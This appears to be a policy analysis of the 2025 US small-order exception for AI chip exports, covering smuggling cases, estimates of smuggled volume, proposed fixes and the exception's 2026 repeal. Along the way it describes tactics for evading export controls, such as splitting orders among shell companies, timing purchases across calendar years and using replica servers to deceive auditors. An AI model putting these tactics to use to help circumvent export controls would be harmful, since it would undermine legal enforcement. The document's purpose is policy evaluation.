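Patel and colleagues had made a similar argument in January, under the heading "The Loophole". Defenders of the rule said it was not onerous because most shipments fell below the limit. Patel and colleagues replied that many smugglers probably bought in small quantities too and would continue unimpeded, "albeit with more of a paper trail". They noted that the Chinese technology company Huawei had already used a complicated network of shell companies to obtain chips and chipmaking tools, and they expected the US government to be caught off guard again. Even so, they thought the rule as a whole would make illegal reexports much more difficult.

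Research on smuggling supports the concern about shell companies. In a report on the wider trade in smuggled chips, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says smugglers use overseas shell companies and simple tricks such as labeling shipments as tea or toys (CNAS 2025). *AI chip smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two smuggling patterns, one of which involves many shell companies buying small quantities from distributors.

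Oracle's Ken Glueck objected to the reach of the controls rather than the gaps in them. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, written before BIS published the final text, Glueck (2025) called the planned rule "wildly overbroad". For someone who holds that view, a generous exception reduces the damage, and lowering the limit would make the rule worse.

### Replies in defense of the exception

The best reply to Anthropic is that the earlier law was looser. Before the rule, a shell company in Malaysia could order 34,000 H100s without a license if it had no parent or headquarters in a restricted country. Under the rule, it would have needed a license or validated status for most of them, or it would have had to split the order among at least ten companies that appeared to have different owners. CSIS similarly calls small orders one of the few remaining loopholes but notes that they involve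 much smaller quantities. It also compares export controls to speed bumps rather than walls. By that standard, the exception could let some smugglers through as long as the rule made large-scale smuggling slower and more expensive.

This reply is weaker for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other countries where sellers already needed licenses. If the exception applied there, it would have removed a license review that shell companies previously had to pass.

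BIS set a single limit for each parent company across all sellers, so splitting orders to get around it was illegal. But a dishonest buyer only had to hide its other purchases from each seller.

The exclusion of distributors was aimed more directly at the pattern that IAPS describes. A shell company could not have used the exception to buy from a reseller's stock. It would have had to buy from a supplier that delivered to it directly, and that supplier could have asked where the servers would go. A company without a suitable building for two megawatts of servers would have had trouble explaining an order for a full year's allowance, though it could have rented data center space for long enough to satisfy the supplier.

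The threat of punishment might have discouraged some buyers from signing false certificates. Section 740.29 sets no penalty for this, but the Export Control Reform Act prohibits false statements made in connection with an export. A person who willfully breaks that law can face up to 20 years in prison. The threat is more convincing to an established company with American business than to a shell company whose directors live beyond the reach of US courts.

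Using more shell companies also increases the chance that investigators will discover one. Suppose that a smuggler uses 20 and that BIS has a 10 percent chance of catching each, independently of the others. BIS would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one. But on average it would catch only two, and the smuggler would keep the chips from the other 18, about 30,600 H100s. The risk of discovery would therefore protect against splitting only if BIS could use one case to find the rest before the chips disappeared.

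The certificates and export filings could have helped with that. Sellers had not needed to notify BIS of most chip sales in Malaysia or Brazil, so even an incomplete record would have been an improvement. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Jimmy Goodrich compared checking data centers without knowing the location of the centers or the chips to looking for a needle in a haystack. A false certificate would still have given investigators a company name and a signature to compare with those on other certificates. But the missing quantities and mismatched company names described earlier would have slowed investigators down.

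On the ChinaTalk podcast, Lennart Heim described a focus on large data centers, which is another reason for treating small orders lightly. This focus is a sensible use of limited staff if large orders are the most dangerous. It works well for finding a company that openly plans a huge cluster, but less well for catching smugglers, who can split a large purchase into small orders. Heim did not discuss splitting on the podcast.

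### Finding out who owns a new company

Some of these replies hold even if a buyer lies. The rule reduced what one company could buy without a license and created records where there had been none. But the limit per parent and the ban on owners based in Tier 3 depended on honest declarations or on someone discovering who really owned the buyer. Penalties also depended on discovering the lie, and the exclusion of distributors worked only if a seller could tell a reseller from a buyer that would keep the chips.

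New companies are the hardest to check because they have no past accounts or customers, and the shareholder listed in a company register may be holding the shares for someone else. BIS did not tell sellers which documents to collect to confirm ownership. Sellers did have a duty to investigate beyond obtaining the certificate, because they had to heed BIS's red flags, which include a customer with little or no business background. CSIS treats this as an open question.

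A month-old company that ordered $40 million of servers would have fit that description, but so would an honest cloud start-up. Both would be new, with large orders and few customers, and might have foreign investors. Refusing all such buyers would have shut out some of the companies the exception was supposed to help, but a well-prepared shell company could have passed if sellers accepted any plausible explanation.

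Ownership checks can fail even when nobody hides the parent company. According to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, US officials worried in 2026 that Chinese companies such as Alibaba could buy advanced Nvidia systems through overseas subsidiaries. Enforcers had not consistently traced purchases to the parent company. Finding the person behind a new shell company is much harder than linking a well-known company to its subsidiary.

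A perfect ownership check would also have missed an established company that sold its allowance to a smuggler, because the company would have told the truth about its owners. To catch that, BIS would have needed to know where the chips were after delivery. Heim explained on ChinaTalk that validated end users had to account for their chips twice a year and allow inspections. BIS did not require small buyers to report on their chips after delivery, except to give notice when they reached the annual limit.

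## What smuggling cases show about order size and routes

There are no known cases of diversion under the small-order exception, so the closest evidence comes from cases of chips smuggled to China under other rules. The exception would have suited smugglers who mostly bought a few hundred chips at a time, but its annual limit would have hindered those who mostly bought thousands.

### Two methods forecast in 2023

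In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of IAPS described two methods that people linked to the Chinese state could use to smuggle Nvidia chips on a large scale. They estimated how many chips each method would bring into China in 2025. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Many shell companies | A few cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Nvidia's distributors | Nvidia or server makers |
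| Typical purchase | About 100 chips a year per company | Bulk orders |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 1,500 (10 to 190,000) | 14,000 (900 to 210,000) |
| Chance of more than 25,000 chips | 13% | 33% |
| Computing power lost per dollar spent | 20% | 3% |

The shell companies would pose as small businesses, such as biotech firms or insurers. Grunewald and Aird assumed small purchases because distributors rarely keep large stocks and small orders attract little attention. They doubted that BIS could stop this method, since each violation would be minor and smugglers could easily set up new companies. The cloud companies would serve real customers but send many of their chips to China.

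Neither method fits the small-order exception. One owner's annual limit would have covered all 1,500 of the shell companies' chips, but the companies would have bought them from distributors, which the exception excluded. The cloud companies would have bought directly, as the exception required, but 14,000 H100s would have exceeded eight annual limits. To exploit the exception, a smuggler would have needed several companies that each bought directly.

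CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a follow-up to the forecasts, focused more on large orders. It identified high-volume exports as a potential high-risk route and suggested a license or reporting requirement for them. It said small purchases could be exempt from a proposed inspection program, but its example was eight chips or fewer.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The 2023 forecasts turned out to be much too low. Grunewald and Tim Fist had seen a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, based on news investigations and online listings. They thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (Grunewald and Fist 2025, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*).

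*Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips reaching users in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to do both.

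At the export end, Epoch added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, then added chips that bypassed those sellers, which gave about 700,000. The blended estimate gives more weight to the export end, where indictments provide specific quantities.

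The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text but an upper end of 60 percent in a note. Most of the allegations are also unproven.

Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equals about 389 full annual limits under the exception. The low end of its range equals 171 and the high end 942. Most of the smuggling took place in 2024 and 2025, so about 195 owners could have received the median amount by each taking the full limit in both years. These figures only give a sense of scale, because Epoch's total also includes smuggling that didn't involve a buyer with plausible paperwork.

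### Five US prosecutions

Court cases show the size of individual orders and who placed them. Some defendants in two of the five cases below have pleaded guilty. The prosecutors' other claims are allegations.

**Janford Realtor**, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real estate transaction. According to the Justice Department, its owners used it to buy Nvidia chips, some of them from an electronics company in Alabama, and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Fortune (2025) reports that two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 carried 400 A100s in total. Law enforcement disrupted two more shipments.

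Two people in California allegedly founded **ALX Solutions** shortly after the United States began requiring licenses for the chips. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Investigators found from export and business records that those companies had never paid ALX and that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China. Epoch puts the total at about 1,600 H100s, which would average about 76 per shipment.

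The owner of EarthMade Computer, a California reseller, allegedly smuggled servers worth more than $300 million in 2023 and 2024, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, that left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur. They then went on to a buyer in China, according to what a co-conspirator later told an official in Malaysia. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. If each server held eight chips, the 27-server order contained 216 chips at about $35,000 each.

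Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of the Houston shell company **Hao Global**, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Court documents obtained by CyberScoop put the total at more than 7,000 chips, though Epoch counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

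The Wire China describes Hao Global's orders from the server maker Lenovo. In October 2024, Hsu bought 60 H100 circuit boards, each of which can hold eight chips, and claimed that the user was in the United States. The boards went to China through Singapore. Hsu then ordered another 300 boards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand, and agreed with Lenovo to split the order into three transactions. BIS agents intercepted chips from that order in Atlanta in February 2025. The group then turned to warehouses near New York, where agents acted on information about pallets of chips bound for China. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo knew about the scheme.

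The largest case involves people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker that is not a defendant. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. The servers usually passed through Taiwan on their way to the buyer. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the case involves B200s, H100s and H200s. Epoch estimates that it involves about 80,000 chips in all, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

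The accused allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. One of the accused, a broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the former general manager of its Taiwan office remains at large.

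### Two cases from Asia

Grunewald and Fist retell a case from the technology news site The Information that comes closer to the kind of abuse critics of the exception feared. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented data-center space for the chips. The chips stayed there for some weeks, in case Nvidia came to inspect them, and then went to China.

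In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) says prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" and also charged Super Micro employees. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

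### Whether the orders would have fit the exception

None of these orders would have qualified if the sellers and BIS had known that the chips were going to buyers in China, which the exception excluded. The table therefore takes each order as the smugglers described it and applies the diffusion rule as if it had been in force. It assumes that each server or board held eight chips and that the EarthMade chips were H100s.

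| Order | Chips | Share of one annual limit | Result on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford, two shipments | 400 A100s | 7% | Small enough, but doubtful because a reseller was exporting |
| EarthMade, one order | About 216 | 13% | Small enough, but doubtful for the same reason |
| Hao Global, first order | 480 H100s | 28% | Neither a license nor the exception needed, because the stated user was in the US |
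| ALX, all shipments | About 1,600 H100s | 94%, spread over nearly three years | Small enough, but license needed if the recipients were only forwarders |
| Hao Global, second order | 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s | 141% | License needed for at least 701 chips |
| Malaysian shell company | 2,400 H100s | 141% | License needed for at least 701 chips |
| Taiwan, all servers | 1,040 B300s | 209% | License needed if the stated buyer was in Tier 2 |
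| Super Micro, all servers | About 80,000 of several types | About 83 limits | License or validated status needed |

None of the orders clearly qualifies for the exception. The Janford and EarthMade orders come closest, and they fail to qualify only if the ban on sales through distributors covered resellers that exported directly to a buyer. In these two cases, the ban would have been worth having despite the burden on small buyers.

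EarthMade's order would also have been just large enough to require advance notice to BIS, which might have given investigators a lead.

The limit might not have applied to the Taiwanese case. If the stated buyer was a Taiwanese company that had no parent outside Tier 1 and would keep the servers in Taiwan, the Tier 1 exception would have allowed any number of them. A smuggler with a convincing buyer in a Tier 1 country would therefore not have needed the small-order exception.

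The Malaysian order is the easiest to adapt to the exception. The Chinese company could have received 1,200 chips in December and 1,200 in January through the same shell company, or ordered 1,200 through each of two. Both versions would have been illegal because the real parent was in China, but on paper neither would have required a license. A smaller order might also have attracted less attention from Nvidia. The Information, quoted by Epoch, reported that the order of 2,400 was so big that it triggered a mandatory inspection.

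### When the exporter is the smuggler

BIS relied on exporters to check buyers under the exception. In four of the five US cases, the alleged smugglers controlled the exporter. They bought chips inside the United States, where the exception did not apply, and then sent the chips abroad. A company like ALX would have been responsible for checking its own buyer, and it could have forged the certificate or asked an accomplice to sign it.

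The Super Micro case is different because the manufacturer had compliance staff who tried to check on the buyer. But two of the accused held senior positions there and allegedly helped prepare the false documents. Prosecutors also say the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it ordered, which a careful seller might have noticed. A buyer of 1,699 chips would need much less space, so its order would be easier to believe.

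Sellers' checks sometimes work. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an alleged plan to send servers to China through a Thai company. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from Nvidia. Its statement does not cover what they might have obtained from other suppliers.

The exception would have been more useful to smugglers who declared the chips but lied about the buyer than to those who hid the chips. ALX allegedly mislabeled a shipment, and members of the Hao Global network allegedly described chips as ordinary computer parts. Smugglers who do this do not need an exception for AI chips, because their paperwork shows no AI chips. Those who declared the chips openly, as the Malaysian shell company did while lying about the buyer, needed a legal basis to export, and the exception would have provided one without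 a license review.

Before the diffusion rule, they usually had such a reason anyway. Prosecutors said exports to Malaysia and Singapore, ALX's stated destinations, did not require licenses at the time.

### Small orders, resellers and large buyers

The cases do not consistently show smugglers relying on small orders. Epoch lists 12 alleged cases, some from indictments and some from news reports. The next table uses Epoch's estimates to group them by how many annual limits each would have needed in total.

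| Annual limits needed | Cases | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | About 1,750 | Under 1% |
| Two to six | 6 | About 26,600 | 9% |
| More than 60 | 2 | About 252,000 | 90% |

The two largest cases are Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China. Without Megaspeed, Super Micro would account for more than 80 percent of the total.

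Most of the known smuggling, by volume, came from large orders by companies that looked respectable enough to place them. This fits the 2023 forecast that a few large buyers would move more chips than many small ones. It also supports BIS's decision to require a license for large orders, though a license review would have helped only if officials had discovered where the servers were going.

Smaller operations and resellers are more prominent by number of cases. Ten of Epoch's 12 cases would have needed six limits or fewer. Most of the sellers that Grunewald and Fist studied said they worked with several distributors. The EarthMade case, which came after Epoch's list, shows that small orders can add up to a large operation. At about $35,000 per chip, $300 million would buy roughly 8,600 chips, or five annual limits, but the one order with a published size was for 27 servers.

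Evidence from inside China also points to smaller quantities. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, some of which may have been fake. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of individual cards. Epoch assumes that sellers typically handle between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric mean of that range is about 1,560 chips, slightly below the annual limit for H100s.

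A single buyer using the exception could have supplied a typical Chinese seller for a year. But a seller's stock doesn't show how large the original export was, because a large shipment can end up with dozens of sellers. Epoch is unsure how much of the sellers' supply came from big operations.

Some small orders matter even if they add little to China's total. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that a scheme like Hao Global's was unlikely to supply the largest AI clusters, but the chips could go to research institutions or military users that run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the military concern and says China has more than enough domestic chips for that purpose. Heim's point is consistent with BIS's original reason for controlling even small quantities.

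### What the known cases may miss

Large schemes may be easier to find because they involve bigger payments, more people and more equipment that inspectors could spot. A company that buys 100 chips and resells them once may never be noticed. Epoch also notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments, so operations that continue for years are likely to be overrepresented among known cases.

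This bias would have to be extreme to reverse the pattern in chip volume. In Epoch's list, the cases that needed more than one annual limit account for about 160 times as many chips as the cases that needed only one. If investigators had found half of the chips smuggled in the larger cases but only 1 percent of those smuggled in the smaller ones, the smaller cases would still account for only about a quarter of all smuggled chips. This calculation assumes that Epoch's list is accurate, and one or two uncertain cases largely determine the result.

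The list may also be biased toward schemes with a connection to the United States, because American prosecutors can most easily arrest people and seize records there. A foreign shell company that bought directly from a server maker in Taiwan would leave less evidence within their reach, so the lack of such cases in American courts only weakly suggests that these purchases were rare. This kind of buyer could also have used the exception most easily.

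The smugglers also had no reason to stay below 1,699 chips, because no such limit applied when they ordered. Under the diffusion rule, some would probably have divided their purchases. Grunewald and Fist say that setting up a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while uncovering its activities can take years.

Two to six annual limits would have covered each of the six cases in the middle of Epoch's list, and a smuggler could have used one shell company per limit. An operation the size of the Super Micro scheme would have been much harder to divide. Even if each company had bought its full allowance in both 2024 and 2025, the scheme would have needed 42 companies, each with a plausible reason to buy tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers a year.

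## Proposals to tighten small orders, and the rules that apply now

By April 2025, before companies had to comply with the small-order exception, officials and at least one AI developer were discussing a lower limit for it. Other changes would have dealt more directly with shell companies and resale. BIS later abolished the exception, and its current license requirements for chip exports mostly don't depend on the size of an order.

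### A limit of 500 H100s

Anthropic asked BIS in April 2025 to consider reducing the number of H100s that Tier 2 buyers could purchase without review, but did not suggest a figure. The same month, Freifeld reported in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* (Reuters) that the Trump administration was considering a cutoff of 500 H100s, citing a single source for the figure. Officials were also considering replacing the tiers with worldwide licensing and agreements between governments.

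Freifeld describes the cutoff as applying to orders and doesn't say whether it would have been annual. If BIS had lowered the limit from 1,700 H100s to 500 and kept the rest of the exception, each owner could have received 7,912,000 TPP a year. The table compares the two limits.

| | Limit of 26,900,000 TPP | Limit of 500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty owners taking the full limit for one year | 807 million TPP, 102% of the country cap | 237 million TPP, 30% of the country cap |
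| Owners needed to exceed the three-year cap in one year | 30 | 100 |
| Owners needed to exceed it by buying every year | 10 | 34 |
| Annual limits needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations | 20 | 66 |
| B300s per owner per year | 498 | 146 |

Thirty owners would therefore have received 15,000 H100s in a year instead of about 51,000. They would have stayed under the country cap even if they had bought the full amount three years in a row.

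The lower limit would have been less effective against smugglers who split orders among shell companies. They would have needed more than three times as many companies, but setting one up costs very little next to the $12.5 million to $15 million price of 500 H100s. The Malaysian order for 2,400 H100s would have required five companies instead of two, or three if each had bought in both December and January. The Janford and EarthMade orders would have fit under either limit.

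Using more companies would also have made BIS more likely to catch one, but that would have mattered mainly if one arrest led to others.

A hospital buying two eight-chip H100 servers would have used 3 percent of the lower annual limit, so the change would not have affected it. Research centers would have had more trouble. Poland's Helios would have used 88 percent of the limit, and a copy of Denmark's Gefion, with 1,528 H100s, would have needed a license or purchases spread over four calendar years.

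The problem would have grown with each generation of chips. An owner could have bought only one 72-chip GB300 rack a year. By Nvidia's preliminary figures, a rack of 72 Rubin chips would exceed the annual limit. A university could not have bought half a rack one year and the other half the next. BIS could have avoided this by raising the limit as chips improved, but that would gradually have given smugglers more computing power too.

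According to Freifeld, seven Republican senators instead warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that the rule as a whole would push Tier 2 buyers toward "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. A lower limit on small orders would have been more likely to do this to growing cloud companies than to hospitals that needed a few servers, because the cloud companies could not have counted on getting a license.

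### A ceiling for each country

BIS could have kept the limit for each owner and added a limit on the total for each country. Of the changes considered here, only this one would have directly stopped lawful accumulation, in which many independent buyers together receive more than the country cap.

If BIS had set a separate annual ceiling for small orders at a tenth of the three-year country cap, or 79,000,000 TPP, it would have covered about 4,990 H100s, enough for 312 hospitals to buy two servers each. But three cloud companies could have used it up in January by taking their full allowances, and the hospitals would then have had to apply for licenses. To prevent this, BIS would have had to reserve part of the ceiling for very small orders or exempt them from it. A uniform ceiling would also have restricted India much more than Luxembourg.

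Before shipping, sellers would have needed to know how much of the ceiling was left, which they could not have learned from the exception's certificates. BIS would have needed a system in which sellers reserved part of the ceiling when they accepted an order.

The ceiling would have prevented too many chips from building up in one country, but a smuggler could have avoided it by buying chips in several countries and bringing them together later. Ten shell companies in ten countries, each buying in December and January, could have received the 20 allowances needed for a 10²⁶-operation training run. Each company would have used about a third of its country's ceiling in each year.

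### Advance notice with a waiting period

The exception required advance notice of large shipments but did not require the seller to wait. BIS already had a model for a stricter procedure in License Exception NAC, which required 25 days' notice.

For small orders, the waiting period would have worked best if it had depended on the owner's total for the year. If the notice threshold of about 200 H100s had applied to this total instead of to each shipment, every shipment after the first 200 chips would have required notice, no matter which seller sent it.

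In the earlier example, a Chilean company's third order could have taken it 100 chips over the limit without any of its sellers noticing. If BIS had had 25 days and known the quantity of each sale, it could have added up the three orders and stopped the last one. It could also have planned an inspection for soon after delivery, before a dishonest buyer had time to move the chips.

A hospital with two servers would never have reached the threshold. A company building a larger cluster would have waited up to 25 days for each delivery, which is inconvenient but less than half the 62 days that an average license application took in 2025. More of the work would have fallen to the government, because BIS staff would have had to read the notices. A shell company with plausible papers could also have waited 25 days and received its chips, so the delay would have been useful only if BIS had information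 to check the papers against.

### Proof of who owns the buyer

BIS could have required each buyer to name its ultimate parent and any large shareholders, state where the parent has its headquarters, and attach documents from a company register. The certificate in section 740.29 required none of this.

Shell companies could still have lied by naming owners who were holding shares for someone else. But they would have had to make a specific false statement about their owners, which is easier to prosecute than a misleading signature as "ultimate consignee". If sellers had been required to send the documents to BIS instead of keeping them, BIS could also have searched the answers for directors, addresses or investors shared by several buyers. Records kept only by the exporter are a weak safeguard because the exporter is sometimes the smuggler.

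An established private hospital would have had to add a few pages that its lawyers already had. A public hospital might have needed only to name the ministry that ran it, if BIS explained how it treated government owners. Start-ups would have found the requirement harder to meet, because a young cloud company may have several investment funds among its shareholders, and those funds may have promised their own investors confidentiality. BIS would have had to decide how far up the chain of ownership a start-up had to look.

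Ownership checks are now law in a different form. BIS's November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. This goes further than the small-order exception, which let sellers ignore minority shareholders.

### A ban on splitting orders

An older exception, License Exception Shipments of Limited Value (LVS), already had a rule against splitting orders. Under 15 CFR 740.3, a seller can ship certain goods without a license if the order is worth no more than a limit that BIS sets for each type of goods. The seller may not split a larger order to get below that limit, and exporters and buyers may not structure or adjust their orders to meet the limit, individually or together.

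| | LVS | Small-order exception |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Dollar value of an order | TPP received by one owner in a year |
| Annual limit | Twelve times the order limit, for each buyer and type of goods | The same 26,900,000 TPP |
| Ban on dividing an order | Yes | No |
| Ban on arranging orders together to fit the limit | Yes | No |

BIS had less need for such a ban in the small-order exception, because splitting an order did not increase an owner's annual allowance. Without the ban, the LVS limit on each order would have little effect. If the limit is $5,000, a buyer could split a $20,000 purchase into four orders and stay well below the annual maximum of $60,000.

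A ban on splitting orders would have closed two gaps in the small-order exception. A seller could avoid advance notice by dividing a shipment, and a buyer could spread an order over two years' limits by dividing it between December and January. The wording from LVS would have made both violations if the purpose was to get around the threshold or the annual limit.

The ban on arranging orders together would have been more valuable, because the shared limit for each ultimate parent did not cover independent companies that agreed to buy chips for one project. Under the LVS wording, BIS could have acted against a company that let someone else use its allowance, even if the two had no owners in common.

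The main drawback of the ban would have been uncertainty about why a buyer had split an order. A university might buy half a cluster in December and half in January because its grant covers two budget years. An official who saw only the invoices might think the university had split the order to stay within the limit. BIS could have protected such buyers by accepting a dated budget or a building plan as evidence. Like the annual limit, the ban would have had little effect on a smuggler who hid the connection between orders, but it would have given prosecutors a simpler offense to prove once they found that connection.

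### Checks on where the chips are

All these changes except the inspections would have come before delivery, so they would not have caught a buyer that qualified, received its chips and then sold them to a forbidden user. To catch such a buyer, BIS would have needed to know where the chips were months later.

The simplest method would have been an annual report listing each chip's serial number and address. A hospital could have prepared one from its equipment inventory, but a smuggler could have submitted a false one. Faking compliance is harder during an inspection, but the alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case suggests that it may still be possible if the inspector only counts boxes.

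A technical check could have tested how far a chip was from a trusted server in a known place. The server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with its own secret key and send it back. The server would then check the signature and measure how long the reply took. Because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, the delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

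Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal has traveled at most 1,200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it on a device near the server.

A slow reply proves much less, since an honest university may have a poor connection. Some hospitals and laboratories keep their machines off the internet to protect patient data or research. Their chips could not reply at all, so these buyers would have needed occasional inspections or a supervised connection. BIS would also have needed someone to follow up on missing chips. The method would have been most useful for choosing which buyers to visit.

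The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips and make exporters report chips that turn up in the wrong place. This would address diversion better than a lower limit on small orders, because it relies on the chips' location rather than on what the buyer signed. It would not show who really owns a buyer, and a Chinese company could still rent chips that stayed where they were.

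### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026, news reports described a draft US rule that combined licensing with checks after delivery. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a license unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer accepted certain conditions. The table compares the draft with the 2025 exception.

| | Small-order exception of 2025 | Draft of March 2026 |
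|---|---|---|
| Unit | One owner's purchases in a calendar year | One installation |
| Size | 26,900,000 TPP, or 1,699 H100s | Fewer than 1,000 chips |
| How to avoid a license | Meet the tests for the buyer and delivery, and file the paperwork | Seller monitors the chips and buyer accepts conditions |
| Seller's main work | Before the sale | After delivery as well |
| Buyer's part | Sign a certificate | Accept conditions for having the chips |

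Whether the draft's size limit was stricter than the 2025 limit depends on the chip. BIS set the 2025 limit in computing power. If the draft counted physical chips, 1,000 H100s would have equaled 59 percent of the 2025 annual limit, and 1,000 B300s about twice that limit. A research center buying newer chips might therefore have been able to get more computing power under the draft if it accepted the monitoring.

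Counting by installation would also have let a bank with offices in three countries treat each office as a separate installation instead of dividing one allowance among them. A smuggler could have tried the same thing with three sites, but would have had to keep the chips there while the seller monitored them, which is harder than signing three certificates.

Small buyers would have depended on their suppliers being willing to monitor them. A manufacturer may be willing to monitor 900 chips for a cloud company but see little profit in monitoring 16 for a hospital. The manufacturer would also have had a conflict of interest, since reporting a customer could mean losing future sales. It might accept that loss on large orders to protect its reputation, but a small reseller might have less of a reputation to protect.

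BIS had not put this system into force by December 2026. In its November rule, BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement with controls on particular destinations, buyers and uses. Under that rule, a hospital in Chile can avoid a license without accepting monitoring, while a hospital in Brazil still needs one even if it accepts monitoring.

### How BIS removed section 740.29

BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, but left the small-order exception (section 740.29) and the worldwide license requirement in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, a cautious seller to Chile could in principle still have used the exception to comply with the license requirement, even though BIS had promised not to enforce it.

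*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule BIS issued in the Federal Register in July 2026, describes the requirements BIS was actually enforcing. BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. It also required them for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company was.

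Exporters had been confused about the second part. BIS created the headquarters requirement in 2023, but the diffusion rule moved the requirement for the most advanced chips into the new worldwide one. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, exporters could not be sure whether the headquarters requirement still applied to those chips. BIS said in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that it did. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a license, even though an independent Malaysian company did not at the time.

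This guidance placed no new limits on buyers who could have used the small-order exception, because the exception had always excluded companies with a parent in those places. But it mattered to sellers who had read the May 2025 announcement as permission to sell to any company outside China. BIS also told genuine data-center operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had while they waited for further notice.

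The November 2026 rule removed the exception from the regulations, effective 19 November. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, lists section 740.29 among the provisions BIS eliminated, along with the unlimited exception for Tier 1 buyers, the country caps and the allowances for validated data centers.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept some of its 2025 additions, including the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the US rule controlling advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A server shipped from Taiwan to Brazil can therefore still need a US license even if it never enters the United States.

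### Countries outside groups D:1, D:4 and D:5

In most of these countries, a small buyer no longer needs a license or a certificate, and no annual limit applies. A private hospital in Chile or Kenya can order two H100 servers, and a Polish university can order 2,000 H100s. The seller still has to check for forbidden users and uses under Part 744 and find out whether the buyer has a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country.

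The five exceptions are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal and now requires a license to send advanced chips to them or transfer the chips within them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS mentions no exemption for small orders in its summary of the rule.

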